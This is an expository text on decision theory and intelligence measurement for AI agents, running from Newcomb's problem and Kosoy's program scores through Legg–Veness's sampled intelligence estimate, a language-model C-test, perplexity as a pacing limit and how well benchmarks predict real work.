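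Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, which is the one with the highest expected utility given that the player performs it. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and doesn't let the act change the probability of anything it cannot influence. If $K$ stands for such a state of affairs, here a full or an empty box, the two theories give an act $a$ the values

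$$\text{evidential: } \sum_K P(K \mid a)\,u(a,K), \qquad \text{causal: } \sum_K P(K)\,u(a,K).$$

With utility measured in dollars, one-boxing has an evidential value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and two-boxing has an evidential value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The causal value of two-boxing is always 1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, because the player cannot change what is in the box.

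Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the policy that would have been best to commit to before observing anything. It treats a choice as the output of a calculation that a predictor may also have run. An updateless player therefore one-boxes, even if both boxes are transparent and the player can see the million.

### Putting the programmer into the universe

Kosoy scores the decision to install a program using a probability for every history of a universe that includes the computer and, if the evaluator wishes, the people who program it. These probabilities come from the universal distribution, updated on known physics up to a time $t$, as in the section on reference machines. The program is part of the universe's state at time $t$, such as the contents of a computer's memory. Orseau and Ring also score bits that someone puts into the world, but Kosoy's universe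 includes the past events that caused those bits.

If $q_t$ is the program present at time $t$ and $U$ the utility of the whole history, the evidential and causal scores of a program $Q$ are

$$I_{\text{E}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid q_t = Q\,], \qquad I_{\text{C}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{do}(q_t = Q)\,].$$

The evidential score is the average utility of the histories that lead to $Q$. For the causal score, Kosoy imagines a "divine intervention" that writes $Q$ into the memory at time $t$, regardless of what happened before. Events before $t$ keep their original probabilities.

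### When the predictor fills the boxes

Suppose a predictor studies a team of developers on Monday, predicts which program they will install, and fills the boxes accordingly. On Tuesday (time $t$), the developers install either a program that one-boxes or a program that two-boxes, with equal probability. On Wednesday, the program chooses. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever program they install.

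The evidential scores are the same as for a human player. For the causal score, the box is full with probability 0.5 whichever program the intervention writes into memory, so the one-boxer gets 500,000 and the two-boxer gets 501,000. If the predictor instead waits until Tuesday evening and reads the installed program before it fills the boxes, the intervention comes before the prediction and affects it.

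| | Evidential score | Causal score, boxes filled on Monday | Causal score, boxes filled on Tuesday evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | 990,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Two-boxer | 11,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |

The causal score therefore favours a program that finds out when the predictor made its prediction, then takes both boxes if that was before $t$ and one box otherwise, over a program that reasons causally. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem still agree that a player who can make a binding commitment before the prediction should commit to one-boxing. Oesterheld (2019) points out that evidential and causal decision theory both recommend that an agent modify itself to follow a slightly different theory. So the right theory for making one's own choices may differ from the right one to build into an AI.

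If a program cannot find out when the prediction was made, a small chance of a late prediction is enough to change the causal ranking. Let $s$ be the probability that the predictor fills the boxes after installation. The one-boxer then leads by $979{,}000\,s - 1{,}000\,(1-s)$, which is positive once $s$ exceeds about 0.1%.

Kosoy accepts that each score is open to the standard criticism of its theory. The causal score ranks first a program that usually leaves with $1,000, and the evidential score rewards programs for good news they didn't cause. Suppose a company is equally likely to be prosperous or struggling, and prosperity adds 0.5 to its utility whichever agent it installs. Prosperous companies install the specialist nine times in ten, and struggling ones install the generalist nine times in ten. With equal weights for A, B and C, the evidential scores are 0.43 + 0.45 = 0.88 for the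 specialist and 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 for the generalist. The causal scores are 0.43 + 0.25 = 0.68 and 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. The causal ranking is the better guide here because installing the specialist doesn't make a company prosperous. A buyer who knows the company's finances can add them to the model of the universe, which removes the misleading correlation.

### Learning which program the universe contains

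Kosoy's updateless version is meant to avoid both faults. It uses two estimators, programs that predict the utility of a universe within a running time of $T$. Both receive the universe's laws and the random numbers that settle every chance event, and the second one also learns which program the universe contains at time $t$. Each is the most accurate program of its kind, in the sense that its average squared error is as small as possible. If $\omega$ is the description of the universe and the estimators are $U_T$ and $U^*_T$, the value of learning that the program is $Q$ can be written as

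$$u(Q,T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U^*_T(\omega, Q) - U_T(\omega) \;\big|\; q_t = Q\,\bigr].$$

The laws and random numbers already determine which program the developers install, so the extra information is useful only to an estimator that hasn't had time to compute this. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the estimators can't simulate the developers, but can compute that the predictor nearly always foresees the developers' choice. The first estimator's estimate is 500,500, the average of 990,000 and 11,000. The estimate rises by 489,500 given that the program is the one-boxer, and falls by the same amount given that it is the two-boxer.

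The gain from being told the program is zero when the running time is very long, because both estimators can simulate the developers, and when it is very short, because neither can process its input. Kosoy therefore uses $T^*$, the running time at which the gain for $Q$ is highest. This should be long enough to work out the consequences of installing $Q$ but too short to work out that the developers will install it.

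The highest gain is not a suitable score, because it is measured in different universes and with a different running time for each program. One program might raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 in the poor universes that tend to produce it, while another raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 in rich ones. The first has the larger gain but could still do worse than the second in the same universe. Kosoy instead counts a program $Q$ as a best agent if, in the universes that give rise to $Q$, an estimator with running time $T^*$ would not expect more utility from any other program.

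A program either meets this condition or fails it. One that falls just short of the best fails in the same way as one that does nothing, so the condition doesn't help a buyer choose between two imperfect agents. Kosoy suggests a number for such agents but is not sure it is the right one.

There is also no proof that any program meets the condition, and the running example shows that there may not be one. Suppose that developers can install only the specialist or the generalist. Developers in universes with environment A install the generalist, and those in universes with B or C install the specialist. The specialist would earn 0.9 instead of 0.5 where developers install the generalist, and the generalist would earn 0.5 instead of 0.2 where they install the specialist. Neither program is the best one for the universes where it is installed, so there is no best agent in this example.

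More than one program can also meet the condition. Suppose the predictor uses a shortcut that is much faster than simulating the developers. At some running times, the estimators can determine what is in the box but not which program will open it. At those running times, the information that the program is the two-boxer raises the estimate by about $20 on average, and switching to the one-boxer would lower it by $1,000. The two-boxer therefore seems to meet the condition at its own best running time, and the one-boxer meets it at a shorter one.

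### The 2014 revision

A year later Kosoy described this attempt as unsatisfactory and replaced it. The new version, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), gives every program a number, defined as the value of a decision in the problem "what should I program into my robot?"

The revision replaces the limit on running time with a limit on proof length. It uses a method by Benja, a forum member, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. The method tosses a fair coin for the truth of each statement in a formal system, then discards every combination of results that leads to a contradiction provable in at most $D$ symbols. The probability of a statement is the share of the remaining combinations in which it is true. Statements with short proofs get probability 1, statements with short refutations get 0, and many others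 get values in between. As $D$ grows, more statements get probability 0 or 1.

To evaluate program $Q$ in a possible universe $H$, Kosoy supposes that $H$ contains $Q$ and calculates the expected utility at the greatest $D$ for which this supposition has not yet led to a contradiction. The score is the average over all universes:

$$I(Q) = \sum_H w(H)\;\mathbb{E}_{\max}\bigl[\,U(H) \mid \text{“}H \text{ contains } Q\text{”}\,\bigr], \qquad w(H) \propto 2^{-L(H)}\bigl(1 - e^{-t_H/t}\bigr).$$

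Here $L(H)$ is the length of the universe's program and $t_H$ is the time for which the universe obeys the evaluator's model of physics. Unlike the evidential score, which would discard every universe that doesn't contain $Q$, this score keeps every universe and is based on what would follow if it contained $Q$. A program therefore doesn't score higher just because it is common in prosperous universes. This holds as long as short proofs establish whether the company is prosperous before they establish which program it installs.

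In Newcomb's problem, there is a short proof that installing the one-boxer leads to a full box, but only a long proof of what the developers will install. The one-boxer therefore scores higher, even if the predictor fills the boxes before time $t$. As in the earlier version, this result depends on the order in which facts become provable. If there is a short proof of what the box contains that doesn't depend on which agent is installed, supposing that a particular agent is installed no longer changes the contents, and the two-boxer scores higher.

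Researchers who favour updateless theories disagree about how to make such suppositions. According to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Dai and Kosoy both hope to derive them from ordinary conditional probabilities under this kind of mathematical uncertainty, and Dai objects to an approach based on causal diagrams.

The constant $t$ controls how far the evaluator trusts the model of physics, and the definition does not set its value. If $t$ is 1,000 steps, a universe that breaks the model after 10 steps keeps only 1% of its usual weight, while one that obeys it for 5,000 steps keeps 99%. But a reduction to 1% is a penalty of less than seven bits, so if the first universe's program is ten bits shorter than the second's, the first still starts with about ten times the weight. Kosoy replies that such universes matter little if $t$ is large enough, and conjectures that there is a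 critical value above which an agent can use what it knows to learn more.

The revision also offers a score for agents whose goal isn't fixed in advance. The evaluator connects the agent's computer to a storage device, and the model of physics doesn't specify what the device contains. At the start, the device holds a formula for a utility function. The agent reads the formula and then pursues that goal. The score is an average of the results over all such formulas, with more weight on shorter ones. Goal-directed intelligence instead uses the goal that suits a policy best. Neither a stone nor Deep Blue can serve most of the goals on the device. But like the Legg–Hutter score, this score counts abilities that a particular buyer may never need.

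Kosoy knows of no simple description of the agent with the highest score. Computation in these universes takes time and has side effects, so the best program depends on the machine that runs it. The score, like the Legg–Hutter score, is uncomputable.

### Is there a neutral measure of success?

Each of Kosoy's scores gives the top rank to the program that its own decision theory would install, so the scores can't be used to decide which theory is right. A performance measure that all sides accepted would be useful, but Caspar Oesterheld argued in a blog post that none exists and that agreeing on one is probably as hard as agreeing on a decision theory.

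Newcomb's problem illustrates the difficulty. One-boxers win 990,000 on average and two-boxers 11,000, and these averages are the evidential values of the two choices. If the evaluator instead compares what each player won with what the other choice would have won from the same boxes, two-boxers gain 1,000 and one-boxers lose 1,000, which is the difference in causal value. Scoring by track record is not neutral either, as Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, because an agent that repeats whatever has had the best results so far ends up following evidential decision theory.

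Supporters of evidential theory nevertheless appeal to winnings, in an argument that David Lewis called "Why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) discusses a recent version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. The argument is that one-boxers predictably win more on average, so causal decision theory recommends a choice that foreseeably does worse, and it is therefore rational to one-box.

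One reply is that the comparison is unfair. In an early version of Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe objects that one-boxers and two-boxers had different opportunities. About 99 in a hundred one-boxers faced a full box, compared with one in a hundred two-boxers. Among players with a full box, two-boxers leave with 1,001,000 and one-boxers with 1,000,000. In the later version, Chloe eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they have.

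Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem even when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz holds that a player who sees the million should take both boxes because this guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who leaves rich took only one box. On this view, a predictor can reward irrational people, so their wealth is no evidence that they chose well.

*Extracting money from causal decision theorists* describes cases where it is harder to blame unequal opportunities. In the first, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right three times in four. At least one box always contains $3, so by causal reasoning at least one box has an expected value of $1.50 or more, and the buyer takes it. But the chosen box contains the money only a quarter of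 the time, so buying loses 25 cents on average. Walking away would lose nothing, but a measure that holds the contents of the boxes fixed also penalizes walking away, because the buyer leaves behind a box that holds $3 and costs $1.

Evidential theory also loses in some cases. In Weatherson's game, a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the player's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, "Up" pays 40 if the demon guesses right and 400 if it guesses wrong, while "Down" pays nothing, so everyone says "Up". After tails, "Up" pays 28 if the demon is right and 40 if it is wrong, while "Down" pays 44 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the demon's prediction gives it no information about the coin, it guesses at random. These rules give the following expected payoffs after tails.

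| Announcement after tails | Demon predicted "Up" | Demon predicted "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| "Down" | 22 | 44 |

An evidential player expects the demon to be right, compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". This always reveals the coin to the demon, so the player averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42. A player who follows the causal theory that Gallow defends, one of several, compares the row sums, 74 and 66, and says "Up". The demon then learns nothing about the coin, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

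Weatherson argues that arguments from riches prove too much, but doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better, since it does worse in Newcomb's problem. If the prize of 400 were below 60, the evidential player would end up richer, although that prize is irrelevant to what to do after tails, the only case where the two theories differ. Ian Wells had earlier described a game in which evidential players pay to restrict their later choice and so end up poorer. Ahmed replied that evidential and causal players start that game with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that their beliefs also differ in Newcomb's problem, so this defence would undermine the argument from riches there too.

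Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a theory close to Dai's and argue that it does at least as well as evidential and causal theory in every fair problem, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz objects that the theories disagree about what "depends" means. A causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the player can no longer influence. Skalse (2021) gives a method for constructing, for any decision theory, a problem in which another theory does better. One can answer that followers of the two theories don't face the same problem, but Skalse notes that this standard would also change how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem. The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no fact about which theory is better, because an agent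 whose behaviour is fully predictable isn't choosing in the ordinary sense.

Running all the agents in one simulated world would not settle the comparison either, because its designer has to choose how often each problem occurs. If the payoffs in Weatherson's game are in dollars, an agent following Gallow's causal theory gains $85 per game over an evidential agent but loses $979,000 to it in each Newcomb's problem. The game would have to occur about 11,500 times as often as Newcomb's problem for the causal agent to finish ahead.

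Weatherson objects that arguments from riches are about which theory someone would have been best off adopting at the beginning, not about the choice they now face. But someone who builds agents does face that initial choice. A developer who expects the demon to read the installed program should write one that always says "Up", because it will average 127 and ranks first on both the evidential and the causal score.

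## Estimating a score by experiment

An evaluator can calculate what a program that always says "Up" will earn because Weatherson's game has only a few possible outcomes. Most agents and environments are far too complicated for that. The evaluator then has to run the agent and record its rewards. Nobody can run it in every computable environment, so a random sample has to stand for the rest. The procedure has five steps:

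1. Draw environment programs at random, with probabilities that match their weights in the metric.
2. Discard the programs that can't serve as environments, such as those that never write any output.
3. Set a limit on running time and discard the programs that exceed it.
4. Run the agent in each remaining environment for a fixed number of rounds and record its reward.
5. Average the results and report the likely error.

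*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* applies this procedure to the Legg–Hutter score and calls the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Legg and Veness first avoid having to know Kolmogorov complexities. If coin tosses determine the bits of a program, a particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so random drawing already gives each program the right weight. For a sample of programs $p_1, \ldots, p_N$, the estimate is a plain average:

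$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i},$$

where $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ collects in one trial of the environment $p_i$. Every program that computes an environment now adds to its weight, although the shortest still adds the most. The evaluator never learns how complex an environment is, only the length of one program for it.

### A very small reference machine

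Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight instructions. Its instructions move left or right along a tape, add or subtract 1 in the current cell, read or write a symbol, and begin or end a loop. A special symbol marks the end of a program, which makes random programs easy to generate. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol on the tape, so that environments can involve chance.

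In each round, the program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions. The first symbol it writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation. For example, a program of three instructions can read the latest action and write it twice. If actions are numbered from 0 to 4, the agent gets the most reward by always choosing 4, or by always choosing 0 if the program's sign bit reverses the rewards.

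They kept only programs with at least one instruction to read and one to write. A program that never reads the agent's actions treats all agents alike, so leaving it out can't change how the agents rank. The running-time limit of 1,000 steps per round is more of a problem, because it excludes some programs that are merely slow. About 90% of programs stay within the limit, and some of the others would run forever and so define no environment.

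If the missing tenth were all slow environments, an agent that scored 60 on the rest could have a true score anywhere from 44 to 64. One agent would be certain to have a higher true score than another only if it led by more than about 22 points on the rest. Legg and Veness raised the limit and saw no measurable effect, which suggests that the actual error is much smaller than this worst case.

### How many programs are enough

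The standard error, the usual measure of sampling error, halves when the sample size quadruples. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely and each trial gives an agent exactly its value. The generalist always gets 0.5, while the specialist gets 0.9 or 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The generalist's average lead of 0.067 exceeds two standard errors only after about 98 draws.

Legg and Veness used several methods to reduce this work. They grouped programs by length and by patterns of instructions, and drew more often from the groups where results varied most. This made the estimates about four times as efficient. If an evaluator knew that A had a probability of 1/3 and that results in B and C were alike, they could rank the specialist and the generalist after testing each agent once in A and once in B.

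They also ran competing agents on the same programs, so that neither could benefit from an easier sample. The variance of the estimated difference between agents $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat\Upsilon(\pi')] + \mathrm{Var}[\hat\Upsilon(\pi)] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[\hat\Upsilon(\pi'), \hat\Upsilon(\pi)],$$

and the last term is large when both agents find the same environments easy. This helps most in comparing versions of one agent. Suppose a developer improves the specialist by 0.02 in every environment. If both versions run in the same environments, each draw shows a difference of exactly 0.02. With separate samples, the difference would exceed two standard errors only after about 2,200 draws per version. The method doesn't help to compare the specialist with the generalist, whose score never varies.

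Running each program twice, with the rewards reversed the second time, made the test much more efficient for the random agent, but for the others the improvement was usually less than a factor of 1.5. Spreading the trials over several processor cores could easily make the test ten times as fast.

### What the agents scored

Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acts at random. Freq records the average reward for each action and ignores observations. Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action after each observation. Q(λ) also gives credit to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. Each agent ran on 10,000 programs, except MC-AIXI, which needed too much computation to run on that many.

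After 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order listed above, with the random agent scoring zero and MC-AIXI scoring highest. At least on this machine, a very simple learner beats the random agent. Nobody had proved this for Legg and Hutter's ladder of agents. Changes to the test had the following effects.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Shorter trials | Learners score lower, and MC-AIXI loses its place at the top |
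| 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5 | Similar results, with slower learning when there are more symbols |
| Longer observations | Slower learning |
| Observation written before the reward | Similar results |
| Discounted rewards | Similar to shorter trials |
| More computation per round | No measurable effect |

Trial length matters most when choosing an agent. MC-AIXI learns a complex model slowly, and attempts to make it score as well in short trials failed. In trials of 50,000 rounds, more planning consistently raised its score, but extending the model's context beyond eight steps of history did not seem to help further.

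Some of the sampled environments were more complex than critics of the universal distribution might expect. Programs with fewer than five instructions were uninteresting, but a considerable share of the sampled programs had 20 or more. Once a program had about 30 instructions, Legg and Veness often couldn't understand what it did. Their sampling method also reduced the share of programs with ten instructions or fewer from almost 40% to 20%, to focus on longer ones, and then corrected the average for this change.

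The ranking matches what reinforcement learning researchers would have predicted, which is reassuring but not a demanding test. All the variations kept the same basic instructions. A machine modelled on Lisp would give more weight to environments that handle lists, and one modelled on Prolog would give more weight to those based on logical rules. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tested only one machine, but find it encouraging that the first one they tried gave sensible results.

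### A test that adapts, and a comparison with people

A fixed sample of environments wastes time on those that are too easy or too hard for the agent. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test that adapts to the agent. It begins with simple environments and short trials. The environments become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly, while the trials get longer. An evaluator can stop the test at any time and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test is meant to suit agents of any speed and ability, including animals and people. It balances rewards so that acting at random earns zero on average.

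This makes a score much more practical to estimate, but it complicates comparisons. When two agents are tested in different environments, the evaluator can't remove chance differences in sampling by running both on the same programs. The rule that combines performance at different levels into one score also weights those levels.

In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same tasks and found that the people did no better. According to Legg and Veness, each environment had 3, 6 or 9 states, and chance determined which action led from one state to another. Rewards and punishments moved among the states along a fixed random path. The experimenters estimated each environment's complexity by compressing its description with the file-compression program gzip.

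Few would conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of the tasks favoured the algorithm. People learn quickly when a new situation resembles something familiar, but these tasks resembled nothing familiar. Q-learning only has to fill in a small table, and it never forgets an entry. Compressed length doesn't capture this difference, because random connections make a description hard to compress even when the table has only nine states and is easy to fill.

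We therefore learn more from the experiment about the choice of environments than about people. The test scores alone give no reason to prefer a person to a lookup table, even for a job such as nursing. More participants would have made the comparison more precise but would not have fixed this problem. Games or environments with other agents would have given people more chance to use what they know.

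### Measuring the tests before the agents

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, propose a measure that has the same initials as Legg and Veness's but works very differently. It starts from existing tests instead of random programs. Pereyda and Holder object that random sampling rarely produces complex environments and that its results don't show which skills an agent lacks.

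One way to estimate a test's complexity is to train neural networks of many sizes on it, find the smallest network that reaches each level of performance, and add up these sizes over the whole range of levels. To measure how different two tests are, researchers can train a system on mixtures of both. If its performance on a mixture is close to the corresponding average of its performances on the separate tests, the tests count as similar. A larger gap means that the tests have less in common.

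These measurements place each test at a point in space. The point's distance from the origin is the test's complexity, and tests that have less in common lie further apart. The agent's performance on each test, between 0 and 1, then scales that point's distance from the origin. The agent's score is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all the resulting points.

The volume favours breadth much more strongly than an average does. If A, B and C lie at right angles to one another and have complexities $c_A$, $c_B$ and $c_C$, the score is

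$$\tfrac16\,(c_A V_A)(c_B V_B)(c_C V_C).$$

The product of the specialist's values is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, while the generalist's is 0.125. The complexities multiply both scores by the same factor, so they don't affect which is higher. A user who gives A a probability of 0.9 should choose the specialist, which has an expected value of 0.83, but the generalist still ranks higher. An agent that is perfect in A and B but gets nothing in C scores zero.

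The method has an advantage over an average because copying a test doesn't increase its influence. If B and C were the same test, the shape would be a flat triangle, and its area would depend only on A and B. But measured similarity is less objective than the geometry makes it seem, because it depends on which systems the evaluator trains, as Pereyda and Holder acknowledge.

Their first benchmark contains four image-recognition tasks and two versions of balancing a pole on a cart. For the pole tasks, they recorded the actions of a successful controller and asked other systems to predict them. This puts all six tasks in the same form, but the agent no longer has to explore, and its mistakes no longer affect what happens next.

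### A language model as the reference machine

The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, also leaves out exploration. The test taker continues a series of letters, and the test measures difficulty by the shortest program that produces the series. A series is acceptable only if no program of similar length continues it differently. The series *a, b, b, c, c* fails this condition. The next letter is *c* if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, but *d* if every letter after *a* appears twice. Finding the shortest programs takes a lot of computation. For a program of 15 symbols, the designers had to run more than two trillion candidates.

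Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces the minimal machine with a language model. A program is now an instruction in English, and its length depends on how improbable its words are to the model. If $t$ is the visible part of a series and $s$ its continuation, the difficulty is a version of Levin's $Kt$:

$$Kt(s \mid t) = \min_p \bigl\{ -\log_2 P(p \mid t) + \log_2 \tau(p,t) \bigr\}.$$

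The minimum is over all instructions $p$ that lead the model to the right continuation, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes to reach it. For example, the series H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N consists of the first letters of the symbols for the chemical elements. If the model gives the hint "chemical elements" a probability of about one in a million and then needs 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Each additional bit doubles the effort of an ideal search.

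This approach can produce items that no current model solves, because the problem setter starts from the answer. One model invents a rule and lists the terms that follow from it. A small model then confirms that it can continue the series when given a suitable hint, which is much easier than finding the rule from the series alone. The length of the shortest hint found gives an estimate of the item's difficulty, though a shorter hint may exist.

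Of 151 generated items, 107 gave consistent results. With the language model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of these had no alternative continuation of similar complexity, and the model could solve 51 with a hint. Twelve language models then tried to predict the next five terms of each series. Success fell as estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, so the measure predicts fairly well which items are hard.

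A model's ability is the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time. The table gives approximate abilities in bits. Each is the midpoint between the difficulties at which the model's fitted success rate is two thirds and one third.

| Model tested | Reference machine Qwen3-8B | Reference machine Qwen3-14B | Reference machine Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 239 | 160 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 221 | 151 | 153 |
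| Claude Fable 5.1 | 203 | 141 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 121 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 125 | 77 | 98 |

The three strongest models here score above the other two on all three machines, but the order of close pairs varies by machine. Claude Haiku 4.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by about 10 bits on Qwen3-14B and trails it by 20 on Phi-4. If we interpret bits as search effort, these gaps are a thousandfold advantage and a millionfold disadvantage. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because each machine certified a different set of items, with at most 51 in each set.

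The useful range also depends on the machine. With Qwen3-14B, GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate stays below one third from 190 to 380 bits, which leaves room to measure stronger models, although few items lie in that range. With Phi-4, the corresponding range is only 178 to 187 bits.

A reference machine that encodes human culture is closer than BF to what a user knows. But the items also reflect the English language and Western culture, as Hernández-Orallo concedes. He suggests extending the method to games, where an agent would have to act.

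### Prediction in place of environments

One can also drop the puzzles and measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. This takes no graders or designed tasks. The usual measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it:

$$L = -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

This is the model's log-perplexity, or loss, $L$. Perplexity, $e^L$, is the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to guess. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since probable tokens get short codewords. Prediction matters in the theory behind AIXI because AIXI combines an ideal predictor with a planner, so a better predictor supplies one of the two parts such an agent needs.

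In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a large body of data. He proposes using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

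The figures cover 13 models and use text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but considers this unlikely.

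Prediction helps only if the agent uses it to choose its actions, and the measure leaves out whether it does. In the coin game with bent coins, a player who knows the true probabilities of none, one and two heads has an average loss of 1.12 bits per round, while one who believes the coins are fair has a loss of 1.68. But a perfect predictor who guesses "one" wins 0.32 of the rewards, and a player who knows only that two heads is the most common result wins 0.64.

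Language models learn much of this in a later stage of training, when reinforcement learning rewards them for solving problems or completing tasks. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026) lists the figures from Anthropic that illustrate this in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

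| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Someone who chose by loss would pick GPT-4.5 over o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but index values that rise from 130 to 140.

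Comparing models from different developers is even harder. Suppose two models each compress a text to 800 bits, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. Their losses are 4 and 3.2 bits per token, although they predict the text equally well. Reporting bits per character solves this problem, but developers would also have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, such as the 1.12 bits for the bent coins, and nobody knows the corresponding minimum for text, so we can't tell how much room for improvement remains.

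Pachocki had in mind setting limits on AI development rather than choosing an agent. OpenAI wants developers to agree not to cross these limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This gives developers a reason to make a model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter "Z". Such a model would have a high loss on any text with many Zs, so a developer could stay within the limit without giving up much ability. According to Lorica, Kaplan also warns that the limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

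### Whether high scores predict good work

No experiment can prove that a test measures intelligence, as Legg and Veness acknowledge. A user only needs to know whether agents that score higher also do better at the user's intended work. The research group Epoch AI has data on this. Its Capabilities Index uses a statistical method to combine many benchmarks, estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. The group also tests models on tasks from its own work.

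*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that include graphic design and planning research projects. Models must gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. The two are at the top of the index, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model can therefore rank at the top of the index without being able to do this work as well as a person Epoch would employ.

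Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Benchmarks often favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, and designers often choose tasks that distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people. An index that combines many benchmarks can reduce the effect of random errors in each, but it can't remove a bias they share.

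An aggregate score can also hide differences between models on particular tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164, so it is the better choice for that work despite its lower overall score.

In another index, GDPx, the choice of tasks acts as a choice of weights. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes its 206 tasks, which come from fields where the designers expect the most advanced models to matter most. These fields include chip design and cybersecurity but not government or real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first, though the designers consider it bad at software engineering.

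A high correlation between two measures doesn't settle such choices. Across ten models of widely different ability, Hernández-Orallo found a correlation of 0.76 between ability on the new C-test and Epoch's index. Correlations of this kind come mostly from the large differences between weak and strong models. They are much less useful for ranking two models near the top, and buyers usually have to choose between models like these. A buyer can still use the index to rule out models that are clearly too weak, then test the rest on their own tasks.

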